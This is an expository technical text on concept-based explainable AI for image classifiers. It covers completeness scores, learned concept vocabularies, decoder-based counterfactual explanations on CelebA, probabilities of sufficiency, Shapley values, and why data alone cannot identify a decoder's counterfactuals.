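Completeness also does not show that $h$ uses the concepts. If gray hair and wrinkles always occurred together, a vocabulary with only gray hair would be complete for a network that uses only wrinkles. The formula also gives higher scores for agreement with the true labels, so concepts that predict the labels in a different way from $h$ can score well. Finally, a complete vocabulary can leave a great deal in the residual. In the world of coloured bars, colour alone is complete for a network that detects blue, so orientation and position are left to the residual.

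Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare the concepts with the outputs of $h$ instead of the labels. If $c(x)$ is the list of concept values for an input, their error is

$$\inf_q \sqrt{E\,\lVert h(x) - q(c(x))\rVert^2}$$

where $q$ can be any function of the concepts. They prove that this error is at most $L$ times the error made when rebuilding the layer's activations from the concepts. Here $L$ limits how much the rest of the network can amplify a small change. The guarantee is cautious: in tests on an image classifier, using rebuilt activations changed the outputs by only a tenth to a quarter of what the bound allowed. Kůr and colleagues say plainly that their guarantees don't establish whether the concepts are meaningful.

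If the decoder has an exact inverse, $z$ and $w$ together always determine the output. Their joint error is therefore zero whichever concepts are chosen, so the useful measure is the error for $z$ alone.

ICON, the method Rane and colleagues used on the binge-drinking network, splits the variance of a layer's activations into a share for each named concept and a share that none of them explains. It first finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations, then divides the explained variance among the individual concepts. If two correlated concepts could explain the same variance, ICON assigns all of it to the stronger one.

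To test the method, Rane and colleagues pasted a microscope lens onto some of the melanoma pictures used to train skin-cancer classifiers. As the proportion of altered pictures grew from 0 to 90 percent, the lens's share of the listed concepts' total importance in the final output rose from about 0 to 43 percent. For a network that had never seen the lens in training, that share stayed below 1 percent in the last two layers, even when the lens and melanoma were strongly correlated in the audit pictures. A linear probe, which only tests whether one can read the concept from the activations, put the lens's share at up to 12 percent.

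They also audited a network that estimates people's ages from brain scans. True age explained about 77 percent of the variance in its output, a few other concepts together explained less than 1 percent, and about 22 percent remained unexplained. The unexplained share matters because some researchers hope that the gap between estimated and true age is a sign of disease, and the vocabulary captured almost none of the variance that true age did not explain.

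The unexplained share may come from a concept missing from the list or from a listed concept that the network encodes non-linearly, and ICON can't yet distinguish the two. The method is also observational. Assigning shared variance to the stronger of two correlated concepts reduces false alarms, but it could hide a weaker concept that the network uses. Rane and colleagues recommend following up with targeted tests.

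### Where vocabularies come from

Human labels provide concepts with clear names, and a decoder can learn from the labels directly. But they are expensive and cover only the concepts someone thought to label. Yeh and colleagues add that concepts suggested by people may carry confirmation bias.

A language model can suggest a list much more cheaply. In one such method, Label-Free CBM, a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, detects which pictures show them. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) checked this method against human labels using the F1 score, which is 1 if a detector finds every case and raises no false alarms. The method scored 0.45 for bird attributes and 0.58 for skin lesions, so a concept can have a good name but a poor detector. CLIP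 dates from 2021, and newer models may do better, but the approach will remain weakest in specialised fields that their training data barely covers.

Sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into a small number of active features, find candidate concepts in $h$ itself. Bjøru and colleagues suggest using them to propose concepts that aren't shaped by anyone's expectations. This helps with the first demand on a vocabulary, since the features come from the network's own computation, but they may not be independent of what is left out, and people may not be able to name them. Citing the benchmark SAEBench, Kůr and colleagues also warn that better scores on the usual technical measures need not make the features more useful for interpretation.

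### Learning the concepts together with a decoder

The remaining option is to learn the vocabulary and the decoder together, guided by the responses of $h$. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) does this for a network that recognises the handwritten letters A to F.

Each concept $z_i$ is a switch with the value 0 or 1. It has its own part of the residual, $w_i$, which describes how the concept looks when it is present. Another part, $w_0$, describes the image as a whole. The decoder builds the image as

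$$x = \alpha(z_1 w_1, \dots, z_m w_m, w_0)$$

If $z_1$ stands for a bottom stroke, $w_1$ might be the stroke's length and $w_0$ the letter's slant. Setting $z_1$ to 0 erases the stroke, whatever its length. Tran and colleagues keep every $w_i$ well above zero, because otherwise a stroke that is on could look almost the same as one that is off.

Training pursues three goals at once:

1. The encoder and decoder should reproduce the original images.
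2. The switches should have a large effect on $h$. For each combination of switches, the method decodes images with random residuals and runs $h$ on them. It then rewards switches that reveal a lot about the output, weighting each combination by how often it occurs in the data.
3. Flipping a switch should make a simple change. It should alter few pixels, and turning a concept on should only add ink.

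With three switches and no stroke labels, the method found a bottom stroke, a middle stroke and a right stroke. It could then explain why $h$ read one letter as an E. Without its bottom stroke, the letter would have been read as an F, without its middle stroke as a C, and with an added right stroke as a B.

The third goal was essential. When Tran and colleagues left it out for a network that reads the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, one switch replaced every 4, 7 or 9 with a 1, which had a very large effect on the output but explained nothing. With the third goal restored, the method found the top stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. A preference for small changes that only add ink suits gray-scale characters, but the equivalent for portraits is not obvious.

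The learned concepts also differed from one training run to the next. Tran and colleagues point out that a user could keep retraining until pleasing concepts appeared. They found that the third goal made the runs more consistent, though they compared only the best four of ten. The inverse is also incomplete. An image without a bottom stroke contains no information about how long the stroke would have been, so if we switch the stroke on, we can only guess its length.

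*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a newer method, keeps the decoder but learns one set of concepts for several classifiers. It trains small decision trees to imitate each classifier from the concepts that classifier needs. The trees are easy to read, but they explain $h$ only as far as they imitate it correctly. The training also pushes the concepts towards statistical independence. Tran and colleagues had argued against assuming independence, because useful concepts often occur together, like the middle and bottom strokes of an E.

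De Santis and colleagues also multiply each on-off concept by a list of numbers describing its appearance before decoding. Their concepts matched human labels better than Label-Free CBM's on four of five datasets, with an F1 score of 0.55 for bird attributes, and equally well on the fifth, skin lesions. However, their model makes its own predictions from the concepts instead of explaining an existing network. They concede that their decoder is poor at turning the learned concepts back into images, so it could not yet serve as $\alpha$.

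### Concepts without a name

Some variables in a discovered vocabulary may correspond to nothing a person would recognise. Training for simplicity makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Pan and colleagues work out what the variables mean afterwards, by changing one at a time and looking at the decoded results. De Santis and colleagues tested whether 72 participants could name concepts from example images. Participants agreed more closely in how they described a concept than they did with an earlier method, BotCL, and were better at spotting an image that did not belong. But De Santis and colleagues say that someone still has to inspect the concepts by hand.

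A variable that nobody can name after such an inspection has to go into the residual. This keeps the explanations readable, but it may remove what the network relies on. Keeping only familiar variables would then repeat the mistake of listing what the network ought to use. To check for this, one can compute the completeness score with and without the unnamed variables. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.5 without them, for example, the named concepts omit much of what the network needs for its predictions, and the user should be told this along with the explanation.

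## Computing an explanation with the decoder

One of the portraits that Bjøru and colleagues explain shows a young woman who wears makeup and has neither gray hair nor glasses. The network correctly classifies her as young. We need more than one edited picture to tell whether it would have classified her as old if she had been old, because age affects gray hair and glasses in the causal model $M$, and we can't be sure which of them she would have had.

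### One explanation, step by step

The calculation has six steps:

1. Encode the portrait to get $z$ and $w$. Here $z$ = (female, no glasses, makeup, no gray hair, young).
2. Keep the residual $w$ fixed from now on.
3. Apply do(young = 0). Gender and makeup are not effects of age in $M$, so they keep their values.
4. Use $M$ to find how likely each combination of gray hair and glasses would be if she were old, given that she has neither now.
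5. Decode all four combinations with the old $w$, and run $h$ on the four pictures.
6. Add up the probabilities of the combinations that $h$ classifies as old.

| If she had been old | Probability | Output of $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| no gray hair, no glasses | 0.879 | young |
| gray hair only | 0.070 | old |
| glasses only | 0.047 | old |
| gray hair and glasses | 0.004 | old |

The last three rows add up to 0.121, so the network would probably have called her young even if she had been old. Bjøru and colleagues report the four outputs and the total. Each row's probability follows from that total and their equation for gray hair. For two other people, a man and a woman, the same calculation gives 1.

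To write this as a formula, let $z_i$ be the concept we change, $a$ its new value, $z_D$ the concepts downstream of it and $z_R$ the remaining ones. The probability that the output would have been $y'$ is

$$P\big(\hat{y}_{do(z_i=a)} = y' \mid x\big) = \sum_{d} P\big(z_{D,\,do(z_i=a)} = d \mid z\big)\; I\big[h(\alpha(a, d, z_R, w)) = y'\big]$$

The sum runs over all combinations $d$ of downstream values, and $I[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. All the uncertainty is in the first factor, which comes from $M$. If the changed concept has no downstream concepts, as with gray hair, only one picture is possible, so the result is either 0 or 1. For a global explanation, Bjøru and colleagues average the result over all test images that have the same output and the same original value of the concept.

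### The sixteen possible rules for gray hair

Step 4 requires an equation for each downstream concept. In $M$, gray hair depends on gender and youth. That makes four kinds of people, and a rule for gray hair has to say yes or no for each kind, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. The noise term decides which rule applies to a given person. Bjøru and colleagues give five of the rules a positive probability:

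| Who has gray hair under this rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| nobody | 0.774 |
| old men | 0.151 |
| all old people | 0.071 |
| all men and all old people | 0.003 |
| everybody | 0.001 |

They exclude the other eleven, including every rule under which somebody would have gray hair when young but not when old.

The portrait shows that the woman has no gray hair, so the rule "everybody" can't apply to her. The other four rules have probabilities that sum to 0.999. Two of them, with a combined probability of 0.074, would give her gray hair in old age, so her probability of gray hair in old age is 0.074/0.999, or about 7 percent. For a dark-haired young man, the rule "all men and all old people" can't apply either, so his probability is (0.151 + 0.071)/0.996, or about 22 percent. The heated apartment example used the same procedure, where we inferred the noise from the facts before changing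 anything.

These probabilities describe CelebA, which contains few gray-haired people. Taken literally, they imply that 77 percent of people would never go gray. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that an analyst could adjust the probabilities to get more realistic explanations.

The number of rules grows very quickly. A third yes-or-no cause of gray hair would raise it from 16 to 256, and a fourth to 65,536.

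### A number, an interval or an average

CelebA supplies only four numbers about this part of $M$, the shares of gray-haired people among young women, young men, old women and old men. Because the rules' probabilities must add up to 1, these numbers are enough to determine the probabilities of five rules, but not sixteen. Someone therefore has to use what they know about hair to exclude rules. Bjøru and colleagues warn that no amount of data, even from experiments, can reveal the true equations.

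A fully specified structural causal model, with equations and noise probabilities, gives a single number such as 0.121. If we allow all sixteen rules and know only that their probabilities fit the data, we get an interval instead. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the interval for one cause and one effect. Let $p_1$ be the share of old people with gray hair and $p_0$ the share of young people with gray hair, and assume that nothing confounds age and hair colour. The probability that a young person without gray hair would have had it if old is then at least

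$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{1 - p_0} \qquad \text{and at most} \qquad \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{1 - p_0}$$

The rules above imply $p_1 = 0.075$ and $p_0 = 0.001$ for women, so the interval runs from 0.074 to 0.075. If age never turns gray hair dark again, the lower end is the exact answer. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and Bjøru and colleagues adopt it when they exclude rules that make people gray only in youth.

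This interval is narrow because hardly any young women have gray hair. Other intervals can be too wide to be useful. Suppose that half of all young people and half of all old people wear glasses. If age has no effect on glasses, a young person without them would not have worn them when old either. If everybody wears glasses at exactly one of the two ages, this person certainly would have. Both models fit the data perfectly, so the interval runs from 0 to 1. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026 text) narrows such intervals by using partial knowledge to rule out some of the possible models.

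For the woman's portrait, the interval with all rules allowed is 0.121 to 0.138. The full model's answer is at the bottom of it.

A causal Bayesian network contains less information, because it has the arrows of $M$ and the probability of each concept given its causes, but no equations. We can use it to answer interventional questions, including those about population averages such as the causal concept effect (CaCE), but not counterfactual ones. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, illustrate the difference with loans. An interventional question is how many applicants would get a loan if everyone chose to repay within 24 months. It becomes counterfactual if we ask only about applicants the bank rejected, because the rejection may itself have resulted from the repayment period they chose.

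For the woman's portrait, a causal Bayesian network gives 0.137. It samples her hair and glasses as it would for any old woman with makeup, without using her current hair or lack of glasses. Almost all of the difference from 0.121 comes from glasses. In this model, someone who doesn't wear glasses when young is slightly less likely than average to wear them when old.

### Sufficiency, necessity and the contrastive sentence

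The figure of 0.121 is a probability of sufficiency, which Tian and Pearl define as the probability that an effect would have occurred if the cause had been present, given that both were absent. For example, a policy maker might ask how likely a healthy, unexposed person would have been to fall ill if exposed to a chemical. The probability of necessity applies to a person who was exposed and fell ill. It is the probability that they would have stayed healthy without the exposure, and courts need it to decide who is responsible.

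For a concept $z_i$ and an output $\hat{y}$ that can each be 0 or 1, the definitions are

$$PS = P\big(\hat{y}_{do(z_i=1)} = 1 \mid z_i = 0, \hat{y} = 0\big), \qquad PN = P\big(\hat{y}_{do(z_i=0)} = 0 \mid z_i = 1, \hat{y} = 1\big)$$

When the concept and the output each have only two possible values, a change to the concept that is sufficient to change the output also shows that the concept's original value was necessary for the original output. For example, if gray hair would have made the output "old", then hair that was not gray was necessary for the output "young".

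This no longer holds with three values. Suppose the concept is hair colour, with the values black, brown and gray, and the network outputs "young" for a man with black hair. Gray hair may be sufficient for "old", while brown hair would still give "young". In that case, black hair is not necessary for "young".

Galhotra and colleagues use both quantities to explain decisions based on tabular data, where no decoder is needed. In one of their explanations, a rejected loan applicant, Maeve, would have had a 28 percent chance of getting the loan if its purpose had been furniture. Bjøru and colleagues adopt this form of sentence for images. It includes the actual concepts and output, the changed concept, and the other output with its probability. For the man in the first portrait, it would read: "This man does not have gray hair, and the network classified him as young. If he had had gray hair,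 it would have classified him as old with probability 1."

Several such sentences may be true of one portrait. Bjøru and colleagues prefer those that involve changing few concepts and have a high probability, and they suggest leaving out the probability when it exceeds a chosen threshold. They do not yet have a method for finding the best sentence. With five yes-or-no concepts, a computer can try all 31 possible changes to a portrait, but the number roughly doubles with each added concept.

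### The CelebA study

Bjøru and colleagues trained two classifiers on CelebA, one for "young" and one for "attractive". Both are ResNet-50s, a standard 50-layer image network, with accuracy above 80 percent. To draw the arrows in $M$, they detected which concepts depend on each other in the data and used a large language model to choose most of the directions. The decoder was StarGAN, and the test set contained 2,000 images.

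Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, train the editor with three goals. Its pictures should look real to a second network that tries to spot fakes, a classifier should find the requested concepts in them, and the edit should be reversible. In the notation used here, the penalty for the third goal is

$$E\,\lVert x - \alpha(z, \alpha(z', x)) \rVert_1$$

which is small if changing the concepts to $z'$ and back to $z$ returns the original picture. Choi and colleagues give it ten times the weight of either of the other goals. It discourages the editor from discarding information about the person. But an editor that darkened the background whenever it added gray hair, and lightened it again on the way back, would incur no penalty.

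For the age classifier, the scores are the probabilities that a change would turn the output from "young" to "old":

| Change | People | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| gray hair added | all | 0.318 |
| gray hair added | men | 0.580 |
| gray hair added | women | 0.181 |
| glasses added | all | 0.002 |
| makeup removed | all | 0.000 |
| made old | all | 0.972 |

Gray hair doesn't affect any of the other concepts, so its score is a simple proportion. The network classified 1,505 people without gray hair in the test set as young. When the editor gave them gray hair, the network classified about 479 of them as old. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that a developer could take this as a reason to look for bias before using the classifier. The difference between men and women would be a good place to start.

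The score for gray hair was 0.814 among men with glasses and 0.559 among men without them. Yet adding glasses almost never changed the output. These results are compatible because the probability of sufficiency counts only changes that cross the decision boundary. Glasses may move a face closer to the boundary with "old", so that adding gray hair is then enough to cross it. The men with glasses may also simply have been older. Women with glasses scored 0.400, but that is six of only 15 women.

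The score for age itself is less informative than it looks. When Bjøru and colleagues treated the concepts as independent, so that making a person older didn't change their hair or glasses, the score fell only from 0.972 to 0.966. Nearly all of the effect of age must therefore come from signs other than gray hair and glasses, such as the wrinkles that the editor draws, and the explanation doesn't show which of these signs matter. A high score is also unsurprising, because the editor learned to draw faces that a classifier recognises as old.

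Treating concepts as independent made a larger difference for makeup. Bjøru and colleagues took young women without makeup whom the second network classified as not attractive, and estimated how often makeup would have changed the output. The full model gives 0.410, while treating the concepts as independent gives 0.353. All models with the same arrows that fit the data give between 0.401 and 0.442. In $M$, makeup makes a pointy nose and arched eyebrows more likely, since it affects how they appear. Adding a pointy nose alone changed the output for 35 percent of young women who lacked one, so part of makeup's effect plausibly comes from making the nose look pointy.

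The value of 0.353 lies below the whole interval, so no choice of equations could produce it with these arrows. But the interval covers only uncertainty about the equations, and the arrows might also be wrong. If women with pointy noses were labelled as wearing makeup more often for some unrelated reason, makeup would have no effect on noses, and 0.353 would be closer to the truth. Bjøru and colleagues leave the effect of wrong arrows to future work.

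### Why TCAV gives different scores

Bjøru and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for the attractiveness classifier, using its second-to-last convolutional layer. For women classified as not attractive, the two methods gave these results:

| Change | Probability of sufficiency | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| big nose removed | 0.574 | 0.745 |
| pointy nose added | 0.350 | 0.660 |
| bushy eyebrows added | 0.177 | 0.182 |
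| bushy eyebrows removed | 0.000 | 0.835 |
| arched eyebrows added | 0.034 | 0.995 |
| arched eyebrows removed | 0.085 | 0.011 |

TCAV measures how often a tiny push towards a concept raises the score for "attractive", while the probability of sufficiency measures how often the output flips. The TCAV score of 0.995 and the probability of sufficiency of 0.034 would therefore both be correct if arched eyebrows raised the score slightly for almost everyone, but rarely enough to flip the output.

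That can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing arched eyebrows made the output "attractive" for 8.5 percent of the women, but judging by the concept vector, it should have helped only 1.1 percent. (The groups differ slightly, because the sufficiency scores cover only young women.) So the edited picture and the concept vector probably don't represent the same change. Bjøru and colleagues suspect the vector is wrong, but the problem could equally be the editor, if it altered more than the eyebrows. This is plausible because, in the same study, adding stubble to women's faces made the output "attractive" for 13.9 percent of them, which is hard to explain by the stubble.

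### Where the study breaks its own assumptions

Bjøru and colleagues name several weaknesses in their study, and each affects how far we can trust particular numbers.

The editor uses the whole original portrait as its residual, so traces of the old concepts can survive an edit. The network still classified the woman in the first example as "young" after the editor had aged her without adding gray hair or glasses. Her score of 0.121 could mean that the network missed clear signs of age or that the editor drew too few of them, and only the first would be a fact about the network.

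Age has only two values, and the editor pulls every face towards a typical young or typical old person. If a person was labelled old but the network classified them as young, any edit might therefore change the output to "old", which would inflate every score. The results for glasses and makeup suggest that this was rare, because those edits also redraw the face but changed almost no outputs.

Gray hair is a more serious problem. The gray-haired pictures are of poorer quality, and Bjøru and colleagues presume that an unbalanced dataset is the cause. Their rules imply that only about one in a thousand young women and four in a thousand young men in CelebA have gray hair. To compute the score of 0.318, the editor mostly had to draw young people with gray hair, but it was trained on very few pictures of them, and the network on equally few. Some outputs may therefore have changed because the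 pictures were odd rather than because the hair was gray, and the difference between men and women could partly reflect how well the editor drew each.

The two classifiers, the editor, and parts of $M$ were also trained on CelebA, so the score for gray hair may include the effect of an unlisted feature that is correlated with it in that dataset.

Neither classifier follows a known rule, so there is no correct answer to compare the scores with. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) had earlier made such a comparison by explaining a logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight per concept, on 200 faces generated by the image generator StyleGAN2. The scores matched the weights. Youth and heavy makeup had large positive weights for "attractive", and increasing them was most often sufficient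 to change the output from "not attractive".

This was an easy test, because the formula used only concepts and ignored everything else in the picture. Alipour and colleagues also assume that the concepts are independent, but their editor often changes several at once. They consider this realistic, since concepts do occur together in real faces. But an editor that reproduces these patterns shows what people with a given concept tend to look like, not the effect of changing that concept. Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate the effects of different concepts well.

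### Shapley values through a decoder

De Mijolla and colleagues score concepts with Shapley values, as Latent SHAP does, but they decode every mixed list of concepts into an actual input. Let $h_y(x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to class $y$, and let $S$ be a set of concepts that keep their values from the input $x$. All other concepts take their values from another input $x'$, chosen at random from the data. The value of the set, as de Mijolla and colleagues define it, is the average output:

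$$v(S) = E_{x'}\Big[h_y\big(\alpha(z_S(x),\, z_{\bar{S}}(x'))\big)\Big]$$

where $\bar{S}$ contains the concepts outside $S$. The Shapley value of concept $i$ averages the change in $v$ when $i$ joins, over all orders of the $n$ concepts:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The values of all concepts add up to the output for this input minus the average output.

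An invented example shows how this differs from the probability of sufficiency. A network outputs 1 ("old") if a person has gray hair, glasses or both. One person in five has gray hair and one in five has glasses, independently of each other. We want to explain the output for a man who has both.

With no concepts fixed, the average output is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Fixing either concept raises it to 1, so each concept adds 0.64 when fixed first and 0 when fixed second. Both therefore have a Shapley value of 0.32, the average of the two. The probability of sufficiency is 0 for removing either his gray hair or his glasses alone, because the other concept would keep the output at 1. Removing both would change it. The Shapley values are useful for finding what contributed to the output, and the probability of sufficiency for finding what would have changed it.

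Unlike total effects, Shapley values add up. But the formula for $v(S)$ mixes concepts from two inputs without using $M$, so it can combine one person's youth with another's gray hair. If the concepts depend on each other, many of the decoded pictures will show combinations that are rare in the data. The Shapley values also leave out effects that one concept has through another.

In *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models*, Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues (2022) compare a portrait with one edited version of it, instead of averaging over other people, and divide the difference in output among the edits. In one example, they made a face older, balder and more masculine, with less makeup and less blond hair, and its score for "attractive" fell from 0.73 to 0.12. Baldness accounted for 0.34 of the drop and age for 0.28, while masculinity raised the score by 0.07.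 The user can look at both pictures, but the result applies only to that pair. They plan to add a causal model because their editor may change related concepts together.

In their experiment on attractiveness, de Mijolla and colleagues used an editor similar to StarGAN and treated the residual as one more player. To vary the residual, they took another person's portrait and edited its listed concepts to match those of the original. The residual then got its own score, "unlabelled", which accounted for much of the output for one man. This breaks the rule that the residual should stay out of the explanation, but the user can take a large "unlabelled" score as a warning that the vocabulary is missing something.

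For another man, changing "young" strongly affected the output, although the pictures hardly looked different. De Mijolla and colleagues ran the network on a series of such edits, got the same effect, and concluded that the network uses these faint signs of age. However, the same editor made those pictures, and it might have left a trace that the network can detect but people can't. The check would not have revealed such a trace.

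The experiment with synthetic shapes is more convincing because de Mijolla and colleagues knew the rule, which sorted images into six classes by counting the white pixels in the top half. One shape lay entirely in the bottom half, so it belonged to the lowest class. The method correctly attributed this mainly to the shape's vertical position. It gave the shape's size, which was the maximum, a negative score because a large shape would normally have more white pixels in the top half. However, de Mijolla and colleagues had to rotate the decoder's coordinates so that two of them matched horizontal and vertical position.

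With handwritten digits, the rule was again known, but the decoder separated the features less cleanly. The rule checked whether a digit contains a closed hole, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 almost always do and 1, 3, 5 and 7 almost never do. The method correctly gave most of the credit to the digit variable, but it also gave some to the writing style variable. Part of the style credit was right, because some people write a 4 with a closed top and others leave it open. But the style variable also turned some 7s into 9s, which adds a hole by changing the digit. The style score therefore included credit that belonged to the digit, and a user who saw only the variable's name and score could not have known this.

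## Why data alone do not determine the decoder

The calculations so far took the decoder $\alpha$ as given, but it first has to be learned from data. Two decoders can satisfy every assumption of the framework, fit the data perfectly and still lead to opposite explanations.

Suppose the concept $z$ is 0 or 1, the residual $w$ is a standard normal number independent of $z$, and the input $x$ is a pair of numbers. Consider two decoders:

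$$\alpha_{\text{shift}}(z, w) = (z,\; 2z + w), \qquad \alpha_{\text{flip}}(z, w) = (z,\; 2z + (1 - 2z)\,w)$$

For $z = 0$, both decoders give $(0, w)$. For $z = 1$, $\alpha_{\text{shift}}$ gives $(1, 2 + w)$ and $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$ gives $(1, 2 - w)$. Both have an exact inverse, because the first number of $x$ is $z$ and we can then solve for $w$. Since $w$ has a standard normal distribution, which is symmetric around 0, $2 + w$ and $2 - w$ have the same distribution. The two decoders therefore produce the same inputs in the same proportions, and we could not tell which is right from any amount of data on $x$.

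Let the network $h$ output 1 if the second number exceeds 2, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0.5), it outputs 0, and both encoders give $w = 0.5$. Setting $z$ to 1 gives (1, 2.5) under $\alpha_{\text{shift}}$, which changes the output to 1, but (1, 1.5) under $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$, which leaves it at 0. So the sentence "if $z$ had been 1, the network would have output 1" is true under $\alpha_{\text{shift}}$ and false under $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$. The decoders disagree in this way about almost every input with $z = 0$ and output 0.

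Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, use a similar pair of models to warn against trusting a generative model's counterfactuals merely because it fits the data. The coloured bars had the same problem, since numbering the columns from the right changed where a turned bar landed but not which images existed. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that models that predict the outcomes of actions have a similar problem, even with infinite data and a perfect generative model. The problem arises because matching the distribution of outcomes does not determine which noise value belongs to which outcome (*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, 2026).

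### One dimension and many

If we also assume that the second number of $x$ increases with $w$ for each value of $z$, each input in the example has only one possible counterfactual. This assumption excludes $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$, which decreases in $w$ when $z = 1$. The residual then acts as a rank. The value 0.5 is higher than 69 percent of the values that occur with $z = 0$, so its counterfactual is 2.5, which is higher than 69 percent of the values that occur with $z = 1$.

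*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) states the general result for a residual $w$ that is a single number. Counterfactuals are identifiable if $w$ is independent of $z$ and $\alpha$ is strictly monotone in $w$, in the same direction for every $z$. Monotonicity at each $z$ separately is not enough, because $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$ also satisfies it.

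Counterfactuals can be identifiable even when the residual is not. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that two invertible decoders give the same counterfactuals exactly when one invertible function $g$, the same for every $z$, converts the residual of one into the residual of the other. Measuring $w$ in different units therefore leaves the counterfactuals unchanged. Converting between $\alpha_{\text{shift}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$ requires keeping $w$ when $z = 0$ and reversing its sign when $z = 1$, so no single $g$ works for both values of $z$, and the two decoders give different counterfactuals.

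The data in the example can't determine whether $x$ increases with $w$, because that depends on facts about the world. If $w$ were brightness and $z$ meant "this picture is a photographic negative", the brightest picture would become the darkest, so $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$ would have the right form.

In one dimension, only two continuous decoders for each $z$ turn the given residual distribution into the observed one, because a continuous invertible function of one number either increases or decreases. In two dimensions, there are infinitely many. For example, if the residual consists of two independent standard normal numbers, rotating it before decoding doesn't change the distribution of the observed data. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman build alternative decoders by rotating the residual for some concept values and not for others.

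Suppose $\alpha(z, w) = (z,\, 2z + w_1,\, w_2)$ and we observe an input with $z = 0$ and $w = (1, 0)$. Setting $z$ to 1 and keeping $w$ fixed gives (1, 3, 0). If the decoder first rotates the residual $w$ by 90 degrees whenever $z = 1$, the result is (1, 2, 1), and if it rotates $w$ by 180 degrees, the result is (1, 1, 0). All three decoders fit the data equally well.

Rotations are only some of the possibilities. In *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026) prove that if a space has two or more dimensions and the density is smooth and positive everywhere, then without further information every point in the space is a possible counterfactual for every input. A portrait's residual meets the condition on dimensions, since it has far more than two.

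### Choosing a decoder by optimal transport

One way to extend "increasing" to many dimensions is to put the numbers in $x$ in a fixed order and let each increase with its own noise term, given the ones before it. This makes the decoder unique for that order, but a different order can give a different decoder, and pixels have no natural order. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) shows that these ordered models don't need to be increasing throughout, as long as each step has an inverse and the mapping back to the noise carries over from one context to another.

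De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, avoid the choice of order. Among all maps that turn the residual distribution into the distribution of $x$ for a given $z$, they take the one that moves points the least, measured by average squared distance. Such a map satisfies a many-dimensional version of "increasing":

$$\big(\alpha(z, w) - \alpha(z, w')\big) \cdot (w - w') \ge 0$$

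The map is unique under these conditions:

- The residual is independent of the concepts and has as many dimensions as the part of $x$ that the decoder has to build.
- Both distributions have densities that are bounded and strictly positive on bounded, open, convex regions.
- The distribution of the residual is fixed in advance. The main theorem makes it uniform on a cube.

The last condition matters because, as Braun and colleagues point out, a different residual distribution generally gives different counterfactuals, and nobody observes the residual. In an invented example, let the residual $w$ be two independent standard normal numbers, and let the decoder build $(10w_1, w_2)$ for $z = 0$ and $(w_1 + w_2,\, w_1 + 2w_2)$ for $z = 1$. Both are optimal transport maps. The input (0, 1) with $z = 0$ then becomes (1, 2) when we set $z$ to 1. If we instead give the residual the same distribution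 as the inputs with $z = 0$, optimal transport turns (0, 1) into (0.2, 1), yet both decoders fit the data exactly.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also state that changing the concept preserves order in the sense of the inequality above. That is false here, because the change applies the inverse of one map and then a second map. The inputs (2, 0.75) and (4.5, 0.25) become (0.95, 1.7) and (0.7, 0.95). Their difference changes from (2.5, −0.5) to (−0.25, −0.75), and the dot product of these two differences is −0.25. A uniform residual gives the same result. The decoder is still unique, but only because someone chose the rule and the residual.

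De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' main test with a known answer uses ellipses. The decoder has to draw the rest of an ellipse from one point and its angle. The angle is the concept, and the ellipse's two parameters are the residual. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had tried this with angles independent of the residual, and their decoder was off by 607 percent on average. With optimal transport, the error was 0.76 percent. But the true decoder in the original task multiplies each parameter by a positive number, so it already satisfies the optimal transport assumption. A similar decoder without optimal transport had an error of only 2.3 percent, probably because its training favours simple maps. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also edited chest X-rays, where nobody knows the true counterfactuals, and they warn that good scores there are not evidence of causal validity.

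### What labels, experiments, pairs and environments add

**Labels** help find the concepts, but they do not separate $\alpha_{\text{shift}}$ from $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$, since $z$ is visible in every input. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove why finding the concepts requires more than $x$. For any model with two or more independent underlying factors that have a density, infinitely many invertible functions mix the factors completely, so that changing any one changes all the new ones, without changing their joint distribution. For instance, if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal factors, so are $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. A method given only $x$ therefore can't tell the original factors from the mixed ones.

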